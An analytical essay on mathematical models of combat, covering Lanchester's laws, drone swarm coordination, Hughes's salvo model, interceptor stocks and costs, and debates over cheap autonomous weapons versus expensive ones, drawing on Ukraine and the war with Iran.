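The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, advises U.S. forces to assume that enemies will try to cut their connections, for example by jamming or attacking satellites. An autonomous drone can keep flying without its pilot, but a swarm usually still needs radio links between drones to coordinate. If 100 drones lose those links and pick their targets at random, they destroy about 63 targets instead of 100. If they all go for the most obvious target, they may destroy hardly any.

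V2U drones avoid this problem by watching each other's coloured wings instead of using radio. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go before its turn and lead the drones behind it to make the same mistake.

Radio traffic also grows quickly with the size of the swarm, because 25 drones form 300 possible pairs and 300 drones form 44,850. The Economist reported in March 2026 that some Ukrainian analysts thought mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because the networks through which drones share data are hard to scale up. Each drone could instead share data only with its ten nearest neighbours. But adding drones beyond that number would then stop making each one more effective, so g would fall to zero and the exponent would be at most 2.

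Shared software also creates a risk that one fault will disable every drone. Suppose a mission needs at least 80 working drones out of 100, and each drone has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the mission has enough drones about 99.9% of the time. If the 10% is instead the chance that a single fault disables the whole swarm, one mission in ten fails completely, and sending 200 drones doesn't help. An enemy who learns how to trigger the fault could make every mission fail. Bad information can also spread through the swarm, since one drone that mistakes a decoy for a tank may send others to attack it. Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy can't make up for unreliable information and may speed up its consequences.

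### How much should a swarm decide centrally?

A central computer can assign drones to targets without duplication, but only if it receives information from every drone. An article in War on the Rocks argues that a true swarm should adapt in real time without a central controller or a leader drone. Such a swarm would be harder to disable, but its drones might waste more shots.

Human commanders face a similar choice between central and local control. AI could help headquarters process more reports and control more units directly. But in the RAND report on AI and future warfare, Burdette and his co-authors expect command to remain partly decentralised, because units at the front have local information that headquarters lacks. They recommend mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it.

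Coordinating drones in small groups can keep most of the benefit of full coordination. Suppose 100 targets are scattered at random over ten areas of equal size, and headquarters sends ten drones to each area without knowing how many targets are there. If the drones in each area coordinate only with one another, they destroy about 88 targets, compared with 63 for random fire and 100 for perfect central assignment. This requires links between only 450 pairs of drones, instead of 4,950.

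## What changes when weapons arrive in salvos and can be intercepted?

When weapons arrive in salvos and the defender can intercept them, an attack does little damage until it exceeds the defender's capacity to intercept. Beyond that point, nearly every extra weapon gets through. A 20% larger attack may therefore add no damage or more than double it, so no fixed exponent describes the value of numbers. Over a longer campaign, the outcome depends heavily on whether the defender runs out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of missiles and drones.

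### Why missiles don't fit Lanchester's equations

Lanchester's equations describe a steady stream of fire, in which a force that loses men immediately shoots less. The missiles in a salvo arrive all at once, and destroying the ship that fired them doesn't stop those already in flight. Defenders can shoot missiles down, which they can't do with bullets. Each missile or one-way attack drone can be used only once, so the attacker's stock shrinks even if the enemy never fires back.

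How much this matters depends on the size of each salvo. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Wayne Hughes, 1992) revisits Bradley Fiske's calculations for battleships, which assumed that each salvo destroyed enemy strength equal to a tenth of the firing fleet's strength. Under that assumption, a force of 1,000 beats a force of 500 with 841 left, close to the 866 predicted by the square law.

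Hughes, an American naval officer, estimated that in 1942 one carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers and two exchange strikes at the same time, the larger side has one left, as under the linear law. The square law would leave it with the equivalent of 2.2. The smaller side does better than the square law predicts because its aircraft are already on their way when the bombs hit its ships. By 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns stopped so many attacking aircraft that Hughes had to subtract those aircraft from the strike to match the battle results.

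### Hughes's salvo equation

Hughes introduced the missile version in his book *Fleet Tactics* (1986) and developed it in a journal article, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). Suppose A ships fire at B ships. Each attacker fires f good shots, meaning shots that will hit unless something stops them. Each defender intercepts d of them, and w hits put one ship out of action. Then:

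ships put out of action = (f·A − d·B) / w

The result can't be less than zero or more than B. If both sides fire at once, the same equation with the sides swapped gives the attacker's losses. Hughes calls w, the number of hits needed to stop a ship from fighting, its staying power. Sinking a ship takes two to four times as many hits.

Suppose 100 good shots arrive and the defenders can stop 84. Sixteen get through, and if each ship takes four hits to disable (w = 4), they disable four ships. If 120 arrive, 36 get through and disable nine. The attack is 20% larger but scores 125% more hits.

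The defender benefits from the same arithmetic when it adds capacity. If it can intercept 84 of 100 incoming weapons, 16 hit. Raising its capacity to 100 stops them all, while a drop to 68 doubles the hits to 32.

The exponent p on the enemy's numbers is 1 for aimed fire, but here it changes with the size of the attack. At 100 weapons, 1% more weapons score 6.25% more hits, so p is 6.25. At 168 weapons, twice the defender's capacity, p is 2, and for very large attacks it approaches 1. Below 84, extra weapons only use up interceptors.

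Better weapons have the same effect as more weapons. If an attacker launches 200 drones and half are on course to hit, a defence that can intercept 84 of those lets 16 through. If AI guidance raises the share on course to 60%, 120 drones threaten the target and 36 get through. A modest gain in accuracy from AI can therefore more than double the damage when the attack slightly exceeds the defence's capacity, but the same gain would do nothing against a defence with capacity to spare.

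All of this assumes that the defence stops everything up to its limit and nothing beyond it. If it instead stops a fixed 84% of whatever arrives, the threshold disappears.

| Good shots arriving | Get through a fixed capacity of 84 | Get through a fixed 84% interception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 13 |
| 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 120 | 36 | 19 |
| 200 | 116 | 32 |

Both defences stop 84 out of 100, so analysts can't tell from one night's interception rate how close a defence is to collapse. They need to compare attacks of different sizes. Real defences probably combine the two patterns, with some weapons getting through every time and many more once all the interceptors are busy.

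### How much better must a smaller force be?

Hughes found that for a side with half as many ships to match its opponent, each ship needs twice the striking power, interception and staying power, not just one of the three. Suppose ten ships each fire four well-aimed shots, intercept three and are disabled by two hits. They face five ships that each fire eight, intercept six and are disabled by four. Each side fires 40 shots and intercepts 30, so each takes ten hits. That disables five of the ten ships and the equivalent of two and a half of the five, or half of each force.

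If the five ships could intercept only three shots each, 25 of the 40 shots fired at them would get through, and 20 are enough to disable all five. Under the square law, a force can match one twice its size by doubling each ship's firepower and staying power. In the salvo model, it also has to double each ship's defences.

In Hughes's calculations, having more ships was the only advantage that consistently helped. The best choice among firepower, interception and protection depended on the details of the battle. When both sides had much more firepower than their ships could survive, results became unstable and the stronger side no longer reliably won.

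Concentrating a force can then be a liability. Hughes wrote that when one ship can disable several with a single salvo, the classical arguments for concentration no longer hold. But ships that stay together can share their defences. Suppose each of ten ships can intercept three missiles and is disabled by three hits. Together they can intercept 30 missiles, so a salvo of 24 does no damage. If they are too far apart to protect each other, the same salvo can disable four of them, with six missiles fired at each.

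Against 60 missiles, grouping the ships becomes a disadvantage, because an enemy who finds the group can disable all ten. If the ships are scattered and the enemy finds only five, it can disable only those five. Concentration therefore protects a force from small salvos but increases its potential losses from large ones.

But an attacker short of missiles has good reason to concentrate fire. *Effective Attacks In The Salvo Combat Model* (Armstrong, 2006) shows that, with the same two numbers for each ship, six missiles disable a ship if all are fired at it, but do no damage if split evenly between two. Splitting the salvo does more damage only when the attacker has more than nine missiles.

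Tests of the salvo model offer limited support. Hughes describes a study by Thomas Beall in which the model reproduced 14 naval battles from the two world wars fairly well, but only with hit rates and other details that nobody could have known beforehand. Jeffrey Cares compared the missile version with 275 battles in a U.S. Navy war game. The model and the game differed mainly because ships fired at the same targets and larger forces wasted missiles on enemies already out of action.

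### What does chance do to the threshold?

In small battles, chance makes the probability of winning change gradually with the force ratio instead of jumping at a threshold. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) gives each missile and interceptor a 68% chance of success and also varies the damage per hit. Without chance, six ships against six identical ones would destroy each other, and seven against six would be certain to win. With chance, the side with seven ships has a 67% probability of destroying the enemy and keeping some ships of its own. At six against six, each side has a 19% probability of doing so.

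A weaker force should prefer uncertain conditions, such as bad weather or untested tactics, because it loses if everything goes as expected, while a stronger force should prefer predictable conditions. Armstrong also recommends that the attacker fire extra missiles at each target as a safety margin if the target relies mainly on interceptors for defense, even if that means attacking fewer targets.

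Chance matters less in large drone attacks because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Suppose a defender has 120 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success, and never fires at a drone that is already down. It can expect to stop 84. If 84 drones arrive, about two get through on average instead of none. If 74 arrive, at least one gets through in only about 2% of attacks. The threshold is still quite sharp, unless something such as a radar failure affects every interceptor at once.

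### What happens when interceptors run out?

Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones every day. The defender can stop up to 84 a day, starts with 300 interceptors and receives 40 more each night. Each interceptor stops one drone.

| Day | Interceptors available | Drones stopped | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 84 | 16 |
| 5 | 124 | 84 | 16 |
| 6 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 7 and after | 40 | 40 | 60 |

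The defence seems to hold for five days. By the seventh day, nearly four times as many drones get through, although the attacks are no larger. If each kill took two interceptors, the defence would fail on the third day.

The attacker could instead save its drones and send 200 every second day. The defender still stops 84, so 116 get through, compared with 32 over two days of daily attacks. But the defender fires only 84 interceptors in those two days and receives 80, so its stock falls by only four. Saving drones for larger attacks gets more of them past the defender's daily limit, while steady attacks deplete its interceptors faster. In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) warn that attackers can send drones in waves to overwhelm American defences, and that even attacks with one or two drones at a time have run down American stocks.

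The war with Iran depleted American interceptor stocks on a much larger scale. Army Times (2026) cites an estimate by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that American forces had used about 65% of their Patriot interceptors and 38% of their THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. Fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors remained, so the United States had fired up to about 1,850. Replacing those at 50 a month would take about three years. CSIS expects stocks to recover by 2029, according to The Economist's *What happens when interceptor missiles run out?* (2026).

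A defender with few interceptors may have to accept more hits now to avoid a collapse later. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park expects shortages to force the United States and its partners to take such risks. Suppose 100 missiles arrive on each of two days, and the defender has 200 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping a missile. Firing two at each missile stops 91 on average on the first day but leaves no interceptors for the second. Firing one at each stops an average of 70 a day, or 140 in all.

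Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia, too, may be using interceptors faster than it can build them because of Ukraine's drone strikes, according to CBS News' *Ukraine's deep strikes leaving Russia short on air defense missiles*.

### Is interception too expensive?

In *Running Twice as Fast to Stand Still*, Hoffmann (2026) estimates that intercepting a ballistic missile costs the defender about ten times as much as the missile costs the attacker, or more, because each interceptor costs several times as much as the missile and defenders often need at least two. The latest Patriot interceptor costs $4 million to $5 million, according to The Economist. For example, firing two interceptors at $4.5 million each at a $900,000 missile would give a cost ratio of ten to one.

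Some comparisons exaggerate the cost gap between interceptors and drones. Erik Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, compares an SM-3 interceptor costing more than $15 million with Houthi drones costing at most $20,000, a ratio of 750 to one. But the SM-3 is built to intercept ballistic missiles. A fair comparison would use the weapons that ships fire at drones.

The cost ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Spending $9 million to save a $100 million radar is sensible even if the incoming missile was cheap. The ratio matters most in a long war, when both sides keep turning money into weapons. In a short war, the number of interceptors already in stock matters more, because extra money can't produce many more in time. Hoffmann puts the output of production lines in the low to mid double digits per month.

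### Do two kinds of combat now coexist?

Erik Davis, a U.S. Army colonel, argues that armies now face two kinds of combat on the same battlefield. He thinks drones and missiles work as salvos at a distance, so soldiers should spread out because a large group attracts more fire. In close combat, Lanchester's laws still favour concentration, because an army needs many soldiers together to take or hold a position. An army therefore has to suppress the enemy's drones and sensors, gather quickly, attack and disperse again before the drones return.

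Davis's main example is one operator who flies one drone at a time against an approaching tank. The operator can make six attacks, which Davis calls six salvos, before the tank is close enough to fire back. At the one-in-ten success rate he uses in a cost comparison, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

This is a poor example of a salvo in Hughes's sense. Suppose the tank's defences can stop one drone a minute. They would stop all six drones if these arrived a minute apart, but five would hit if all six arrived together. Davis notes that although each rifle has to reload, enough rifles together produce continuous fire. Several hundred operators who each fly one drone at a time also produce continuous fire. If defenders shoot down a fixed share of those drones, the attackers' effectiveness coefficient falls but the exponent stays the same.

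Dispersing can still make sense under continuous fire, because scattered squads are harder to find than a column of vehicles. So Davis's advice may be right even where his explanation is wrong. His account of Hughes also leaves out the benefit of shared defences. A company with several anti-drone guns may be safer if its vehicles stay close enough to cover one another.

Hughes's warning about concentration applies when one unit can disable several enemy units before they respond. At a one-in-ten success rate, a team with 30 drones would disable about three tanks, but one after another, which gives the remaining crews time to hide or fire back. The warning applies much more strongly to large missile attacks and to drones that arrive together. Autonomy could make such attacks more common, because circling drones like those of Ukraine's Pasika system can attack in a salvo.

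### What can the defender change?

The defender's possible responses affect different parts of Hughes's equation. The table applies some of them to 120 incoming weapons and a capacity of 84.

| Response | What changes | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 36 |
| More interceptors | Capacity rises to 100 | 20 |
| Jamming before interception | 20% of incoming weapons go astray | 12 |
| Decoys after interception | 20% of remaining weapons miss | 29 |
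| Stronger protection | Each unit can take twice as many hits | 36, but half the losses |

Jamming helps so much because it leaves fewer drones for the interceptors to stop, but only if the defenders can tell which drones have gone astray. Otherwise they waste interceptors on harmless ones, and about 29 drones still hit. Davis reports that both sides in Ukraine often adapt to new jamming in less than 12 weeks, and that drones guided through fibre-optic cables have made jamming less effective.

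Cheaper interceptors raise both the daily limit and the stock. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine intercepted a smaller share. In the equation, d rose and then fell because Russia changed its weapon.

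The jet drones fly at up to 650 km/h. In September, a Ukrainian member of parliament said that designers could make interceptors that fast, but that producing them cheaply in large numbers was the main obstacle (NV, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026). By December, Ukraine was shooting down 80% of the jet drones, according to its commander-in-chief (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026). At July's launch rate, the other 20% would still be 300 drones a month.

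The United States wants cheaper defences against ballistic missiles as well. In August 2026 the Pentagon awarded a contract to develop an interceptor with a target price of less than $750,000 a shot, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Pentagon awards contract in race to field cheaper interceptors, missiles*. At that price, firing two at a $900,000 missile would reduce the cost ratio from ten to one to about 1.7 to one. Against drones, Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend guns and low-cost rockets, which are already available. But these weapons' short range makes it harder for one unit to protect another.

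Lasers don't use up interceptors, but the time they need for each drone limits how many they can stop. If a laser needs five seconds per drone and can reach a wave of drones for one minute, it can stop twelve. Davis wrote in 2025 that decades of promises about lasers had produced little. *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons* (Drew Lawrence, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the U.S. Army signed a $464.8 million laser contract, which the manufacturer, AeroVironment, called the first American production contract for directed-energy weapons. Chapple's *Magic Bullet?* reports that some armed forces already use lasers, although people in the industry mention "significant caveats".

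High-power microwaves could stop more drones as the wave grows, because one beam can disable many at once. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider them the most capable technology against swarms. If microwaves disabled half of the 120 weapons, the interceptors could stop the other 60. If the drones arrive close together, the microwaves in effect stop a roughly fixed share of them, and a bigger salvo loses much of its advantage. The attacker could respond by shielding the drones' electronics or sending them from several directions.

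AI can also help a defence use the capacity it already has. Pettyjohn and Campbell say detection is often the hardest step, and they recommend using AI to process sensor data and speed up decisions. If a defence can intercept 84 of 100 incoming weapons, but late warning limits it to 90% of that capacity, 24 get through instead of 16. Protection such as armour or concrete shelters depends much less on warning. Hughes considered staying power the part of a ship's design least affected by how a battle unfolds, including mistakes by the ship's own commander.

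## Do cheap autonomous weapons make quantity beat quality?

Cheap autonomous weapons can make quantity beat quality, but how cheap they must be depends on the exponent in Lanchester's laws. If a drone costs a fifth as much as a crewed fighter, it can be up to 25 times less effective under the square law and still win on an equal budget, but at most five times less effective under the linear law. The best-known recent argument for quantity, a 2026 RAND study, relies on the square law, and one of its main examples fails if the exponent is slightly below two. Expensive weapons can also do things that no number of cheap ones can, and cheap weapons tend to become expensive.

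### What does a fixed budget buy?

Suppose two sides each spend M. One buys weapons that cost c and have effectiveness e, so its strength is e × (M/c)^n. The other buys weapons that are k times cheaper and Q times less effective. It gets k times as many, and its strength is

(e/Q) × (k·M/c)^n = (k^n/Q) × e × (M/c)^n

The cheaper force is stronger whenever k^n is larger than Q. Being k times cheaper is therefore worth k^n in quality.

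A lower price can change which side wins even if the exponent stays the same. Suppose a drone is a quarter as effective as a crewed aircraft and both sides spend the same amount. Under the linear law, the drones lose if each costs a third as much as an aircraft, but win if each costs a fifth as much.

Tank production in the Second World War shows how numbers can win even without the square law. According to the Hoover Institution, the Soviets lost over 6,000 armoured vehicles at Kursk and the Germans 1,612, or nearly four to one. But in 1943 Soviet factories built 24,000 T-34 tanks while Germany built 1,800 of its better Panthers, or 13 to one. Germany built other tanks too, so the real gap was smaller. An army can sustain losses of four to one if it builds 13 tanks for each one the enemy builds. The Panther's advantage in quality was also partly theoretical, since more than 150 of the first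 200 were out of action within 48 hours, mostly because they broke down.

### RAND's case for numbers

In a RAND report, Burdette and six co-authors recommend that the U.S. military look for ways to use AI to exploit mass. To see how much quality could offset numbers, they compare two fighters from 1945. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the analysis, Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage, because 3² = 9. The RAND team thinks a nine-to-one advantage in lethality is probably about the best any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

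The report's other example has 300 superior aircraft against 950 cheaper ones, with each superior aircraft again nine times as lethal. The smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the larger one 950² = 902,500. The larger force wins a fight to the finish with about 304 aircraft left.

An air force with three times as many aircraft as its enemy has usually cost more, unless each of its simpler aircraft cost less than a third as much. RAND thinks AI could remove that obstacle. It estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. At that ratio, the 950 aircraft in the example would cost as much as 202 of the better ones, so the winning side would have spent a third less than the side with 300.

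Some of the saving comes from leaving out the cockpit, ejection seat and life support. More may come from lower peacetime running costs. Crewed aircraft have to fly constantly to keep their pilots in practice, while an air force could store robotic ones for years and test them occasionally, as it does missiles. Suppose running a crewed fighter over its lifetime costs twice its purchase price, and running a stored drone costs half of its own. If the fighter costs 4.7 times as much as the drone to buy, it costs 9.4 times as much over its lifetime, including the purchase. The drone would lose much of this advantage if it had to fly every week.

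### The same aircraft under other laws

The table shows both comparisons recalculated with different exponents. The better aircraft is nine times as effective as the cheaper one throughout. In the last column, both sides spend the same amount, and the better aircraft costs 4.7 times as much as the cheaper one.

| Exponent | 300 better aircraft against 950 | 100 better aircraft against 470 |
|---|---|---|
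| 1 (linear law) | Quality wins, 194 left | Quality wins, 48 left |
| 3/2 | Quality wins, 156 left | Quantity wins, 112 left |
| 2 (square law) | Quantity wins, 304 left | Quantity wins, 362 left |

On equal budgets, the cheap force has 4.7 times the numbers. Under the square law, that offsets a 22-fold advantage in quality, far more than the expensive force's ninefold advantage. Under the linear law, it offsets only a 4.7-fold advantage, so the cheap force loses. The two forces are evenly matched when the exponent on numbers is about 1.4. The result in the example with 950 aircraft is much less robust, since the larger force wins only if the exponent is above about 1.9.

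The historical air battles discussed earlier suggest a much lower exponent for air combat, and the Battle of Britain data gave about 0.5. At that value, being 4.7 times cheaper would offset only about a twofold difference in quality. The exponent may be higher for autonomous aircraft with good sensors and long-range missiles, because more of them may be able to fight at once than Spitfires could. The swarm simulations by Clark and colleagues implied an exponent of about 1.7, at which the 470 cheap aircraft would win but the 950 would still lose.

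The outcome also depends on what "nine times as lethal" means. ScienceBlog describes the superior jets as killing nine enemies for each aircraft they lose. If they kept up that rate, as the linear law assumes, 300 of them could destroy 2,700 opponents and would easily beat 950. Under the square law, the jets are so outnumbered that they start by killing fewer than three enemies per loss, and they average about two over the whole battle.

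The same problem affects any estimate of lethality taken from combat records. Suppose jets that are outnumbered three to one shoot down three enemies for each jet lost. Under the linear law, each jet is three times as good as its opponent. An analyst who assumes the square law will conclude that it is nine times as good, because it achieved that result while outnumbered. Using nine in the linear law would exaggerate the jet's quality. With the correct figure of three, the force that is 4.7 times cheaper wins under both laws.

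There is also no reason to expect the quality gap between a J-20 and a Valkyrie to equal the gap between two aircraft from 1945. Under the square law, with equal budgets, the drones would still win if the gap were 15 to one but lose if it were 25 to one. A single historical case is weak evidence for a ceiling on quality, particularly for stealth aircraft. Stealth prevents the enemy from aiming at all, so a thousand drones that can't find a stealth aircraft are not much more dangerous to it than a hundred.

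One-way attack drones fit the argument less well than robotic fighters do, because a drone that destroys itself never gets a second shot.

### What did the PLA Daily article argue?

An article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, made a similar case on 17 March 2026. According to *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley 2026), the article cites Lanchester's square law and argues that swarms of connected, intelligent drones can take full advantage of their numbers. It also argues that mass-producing small systems could partly replace the pursuit of peak performance, which drove up the cost of developing, building and maintaining weapons.

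This combines two of the changes AI could make. Mass production lowers the cost of each drone, and connecting the drones is claimed to raise the exponent. If the connections fail, the army still has cheap drones, but their numbers count for less.

The authors themselves say that winning by quantity depends on mass production, cost control, and logistics that keep supplying drones to the units that use them. They also count morale, command and training as part of combat effectiveness. These matter somewhat less for drones, which don't get tired or frightened, but the authors still want people to make strategic judgements, plan objectives and respond to surprises. McCauley thinks this reliance on human control could reduce what the PLA gains from autonomy.

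The condition about logistics is demanding. If only half of an army's drones reach the battle in time, its strength there falls by half under the linear law and by three-quarters under the square law. Delays therefore do more damage under the square law, which is also the law that makes large numbers of drones most valuable.

Large uncrewed aircraft need a lot of support. *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance* (Sharp 2025) models 500 American drone wingmen, uncrewed jets that accompany piloted fighters, in a war over Taiwan. If they flew out, attacked and returned as fast as possible, they would use up to 4.1 million pounds of fuel in the first 24 hours, or nearly 100 loads for a C-130 transport aircraft.

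The PLA article is evidence of how some Chinese officers think, but it isn't evidence that swarms follow the square law. McCauley says China could change what it buys. If it does, he expects its opponents to need large numbers of cheap countermeasures.

### Precise mass

Militaries used to have to choose between large numbers of weapons and accurate ones. In the Second World War the United States built around 300,000 military aircraft, but fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. It now has far fewer aircraft but far more accurate weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, argue that cheap guidance, commercial satellites, better manufacturing and AI have weakened this trade-off. They call the result "precise mass", meaning uncrewed weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers and accurate enough to hit their targets.

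In the formula, precise mass raises e and lowers c. A drone that is twice as accurate as an older weapon and costs a tenth as much gives 20 times the strength for the same money under the linear law, and 200 times under the square law. Even a 20-fold gain would be a huge change, so the argument for precise mass doesn't depend on the square law.

Horowitz and Schwartz point out that a one-way attack drone can be worth buying even if only 10% or 20% get through. If each drone costs $30,000 and 10% get through, each hit costs $300,000. An air-launched cruise missile can cost $2 million, so if 80% get through, each hit costs $2.5 million, about eight times as much.

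But the two hits may not do the same damage. If destroying a target takes one missile hit but more than eight drone hits, the missile is the cheaper weapon. Drone swarms can't destroy hardened or deeply buried targets at all, according to another Hoover Institution article, so a lower price can't make up for warheads that are too small. A single effectiveness coefficient hides this because it averages over targets the weapon can destroy and targets it can't.

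Horowitz and Schwartz therefore want both kinds of weapon, with cheap ones to overwhelm the defences and stealthy ones to hit the main target. In the earlier example, the defenders can stop 84 weapons, so if an attacker sends 20 cruise missiles at $2 million each, the defenders stop them all. Adding 200 drones at $30,000 each raises the cost of the attack from $40 million to $46 million. If the defenders can't tell the drones from the missiles, about 12 missiles and 124 drones get through. Neither force would have been as useful alone against a target that only the missiles could destroy.

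### Can a few excellent weapons hold back many?

A weapon can reduce an enemy's strength without destroying anything. An attack, or the fear of one, can make the enemy use its forces less efficiently, for example by hiding them, spreading them out or keeping them far from the front. *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* (2024), by Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, calls this virtual attrition.

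They give several historical cases. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces hunted for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, which forced the launch crews to stay hidden and cut launches by half. In 1999 NATO failed to destroy many of Serbia's mobile air-defence launchers, but the Serbs kept them hidden with their radars off, so NATO aircraft could attack with few losses. More recently, Ukraine's small stock of Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles pushed Russia to move part of its Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea.

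Virtual attrition has the greatest effect under the square law, even though that law favours numbers most. Suppose the threat of long-range missiles makes a force of 100 units keep 30 of them out of the battle. Under the square law, the other 70 have 49% of the original strength. If the 30 fight only after the first battle has ended, the two groups have a combined strength of 70² + 30² = 5,800, or 58% of what they would have had together. A few feared weapons can thus weaken a large army by dividing it, as Nelson divided the enemy line at Trafalgar. Under the linear law, the force loses nothing by fighting in two parts.

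Montgomery and colleagues accept that cheap weapons can have the same effect. Drones in Ukraine, for example, have made Russian troops more cautious. But Montgomery and colleagues argue that weapons with more speed, range, stealth and striking power create more uncertainty, because an enemy can see a slow swarm coming and shoot much of it down. They also doubted that cheap drones would matter as much across the distances of the Pacific. In June 2024 they doubted that reliable swarming would be available at a low enough price, though autonomy has improved since then.

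The distance problem is harder to solve with software. Flying farther takes more fuel and usually a larger, more expensive aircraft. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an American air-power think tank, recommended buying low-cost drones in significant numbers but thought their modest payloads made them best suited to jamming, surveillance and communications. It wanted them to supplement stealth aircraft rather than replace them.

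Virtual attrition is real, and comparisons of cost per shot leave it out. But it is hard to measure, and almost anyone selling an expensive weapon can claim that the enemy will fear it. It can also work against the owner of expensive weapons, because an air force with 20 irreplaceable bombers has more reason to hold them back than one with 2,000 drones. Montgomery and colleagues' own example is the United States, which now has to consider delaying reinforcements and keeping critical aircraft and ships further away because of China's missiles.

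Even supporters of expensive aircraft worry about having too few. The Mitchell Institute's *Strategic Attack* (2026) states that American stealth bombers and fighters can survive in heavily defended areas but can't fly enough missions for a war with China. It recommends building a bomber force with at least 200 new B-21s and studying the cost per effect of different weapons.

### Do drone wingmen earn their cost?

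The U.S. Air Force's planned fleet of drone wingmen is a practical test of these arguments. In wargames run by the Mitchell Institute, large numbers of these drones led China to use up many of its missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*. The report on the games found the drones extremely valuable, provided that the Air Force bought them in addition to its planned crewed aircraft. This finding doesn't show whether they are better value than crewed aircraft, because almost any extra weapon helps if nothing has to be given up for it.

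The Financial Times' *From 'Top Gun' to Ghost Bats* (2026) reports a more sceptical assessment from RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI finds that most configurations give a "less effective force mix" than spending the same money and people on more weapons and decoys for piloted jets. Decoys are also cheap and plentiful, so the finding counts against one kind of cheap system but partly supports another.

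### Will the cheap weapons stay cheap?

Military aircraft have long been getting more expensive. The American aerospace executive Norman Augustine extrapolated the trend, half-jokingly, and predicted that a single aircraft would consume the entire U.S. defence budget in 2054. This became known as Augustine's law. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine’s Law*, examines whether fighter costs are on that path. According to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, the Air Force described one of its early autonomous programmes as an attempt to "break the escalating cost trajectory".

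Judged by price alone, the drones achieve this. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* puts their price at roughly a tenth of the first estimate for a crewed sixth-generation fighter. But the comparison leaves out development and upkeep. A 2023 estimate put upkeep for the whole F-35 programme at $1.58 trillion.

Prices for the drones also vary a lot. Sharp gives the Air Force's targets as $10 million to $30 million each. Robot Today reports a manufacturer's target of under $20 million and early programme estimates of about $25–30 million. An F-35 costs about $80 million. The table shows how much worse than an F-35 each drone could be at these prices if a drone fleet is still to match an F-35 fleet bought with the same budget.

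| Price per drone | Drones for the price of one F-35 | Quality gap offset (linear law) | Quality gap offset (square law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 8 | 8× | 64× |
| $20 million | 4 | 4× | 16× |
| $30 million | 2.7 | 2.7× | 7× |

If the F-35 were nine times as effective as the drone, RAND's supposed ceiling, the drone would win under the square law at any price below about $27 million. Cost growth alone could reverse that result, because at $30 million the drone would lose under both laws.

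A higher price can still be worthwhile if it buys enough quality. If the price of a drone doubles, each one must be twice as effective to keep a fleet bought on a fixed budget equally strong under the linear law, and four times as effective under the square law. The RAND team's warning against adding elaborate features to every robotic aircraft makes most sense if the square law holds.

Survivability is the feature most likely to be worth its cost. In Sharp's Taiwan scenario, a fleet of 500 drones that loses 8% of its aircraft per sortie is gone in 23 days. At 4%, only 41 are left after 30 days. Sharp took these rates from American bomber losses over Europe in 1943 and 1944, and thinks losses against China could be higher. Keeping at least 200 drones in the fight for 30 days would take nearly 800 more in reserve. At $10 million each, the 1,300 aircraft would cost $13 billion.

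The same money would buy 500 aircraft at $26 million each, with no reserve. Sharp's drones fly about two sorties a day when they attack and return quickly. At that rate, 200 of the 500 would survive the month if losses were about 1.5% per sortie. The more expensive design therefore breaks even if spending 2.6 times as much on each aircraft cuts its losses from 8% to 1.5%. It would also need fewer spare aircraft at crowded bases. Sharp doesn't say which option would win, because his model leaves out the damage each side does to the other, and he warns against using it alone to decide what to buy.

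## What do the wars in Ukraine and with Iran show?

The wars in Ukraine and with Iran show that cheap drones can destroy far more for their cost than older weapons, but they don't show that the exponent on numbers in Lanchester's laws has changed. Russian losses in Ukraine seem to rise with the number of soldiers Russia exposes to attack. The war with Iran supports the salvo model, in which a defender can run out of interceptors. People flew most of the drones used in Ukraine, so that war is better evidence about cheap weapons than about AI.

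### Who counts the losses?

In *Army of Drones bonus program delivers results*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes on Russian targets in 2025. Nearly 240,000 of them killed or critically wounded soldiers, 62,000 hit light vehicles and 29,000 hit heavy vehicles. The ministry says drones now destroy over 80% of enemy targets.

These figures come from a bonus system that awards points for confirmed hits, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) explains that units can spend the points on more drones, so they have good reason to claim as many hits as they can. The system requires video, which makes it hard to invent a hit, but two units may film the same damaged tank, and a hit doesn't always destroy the target.

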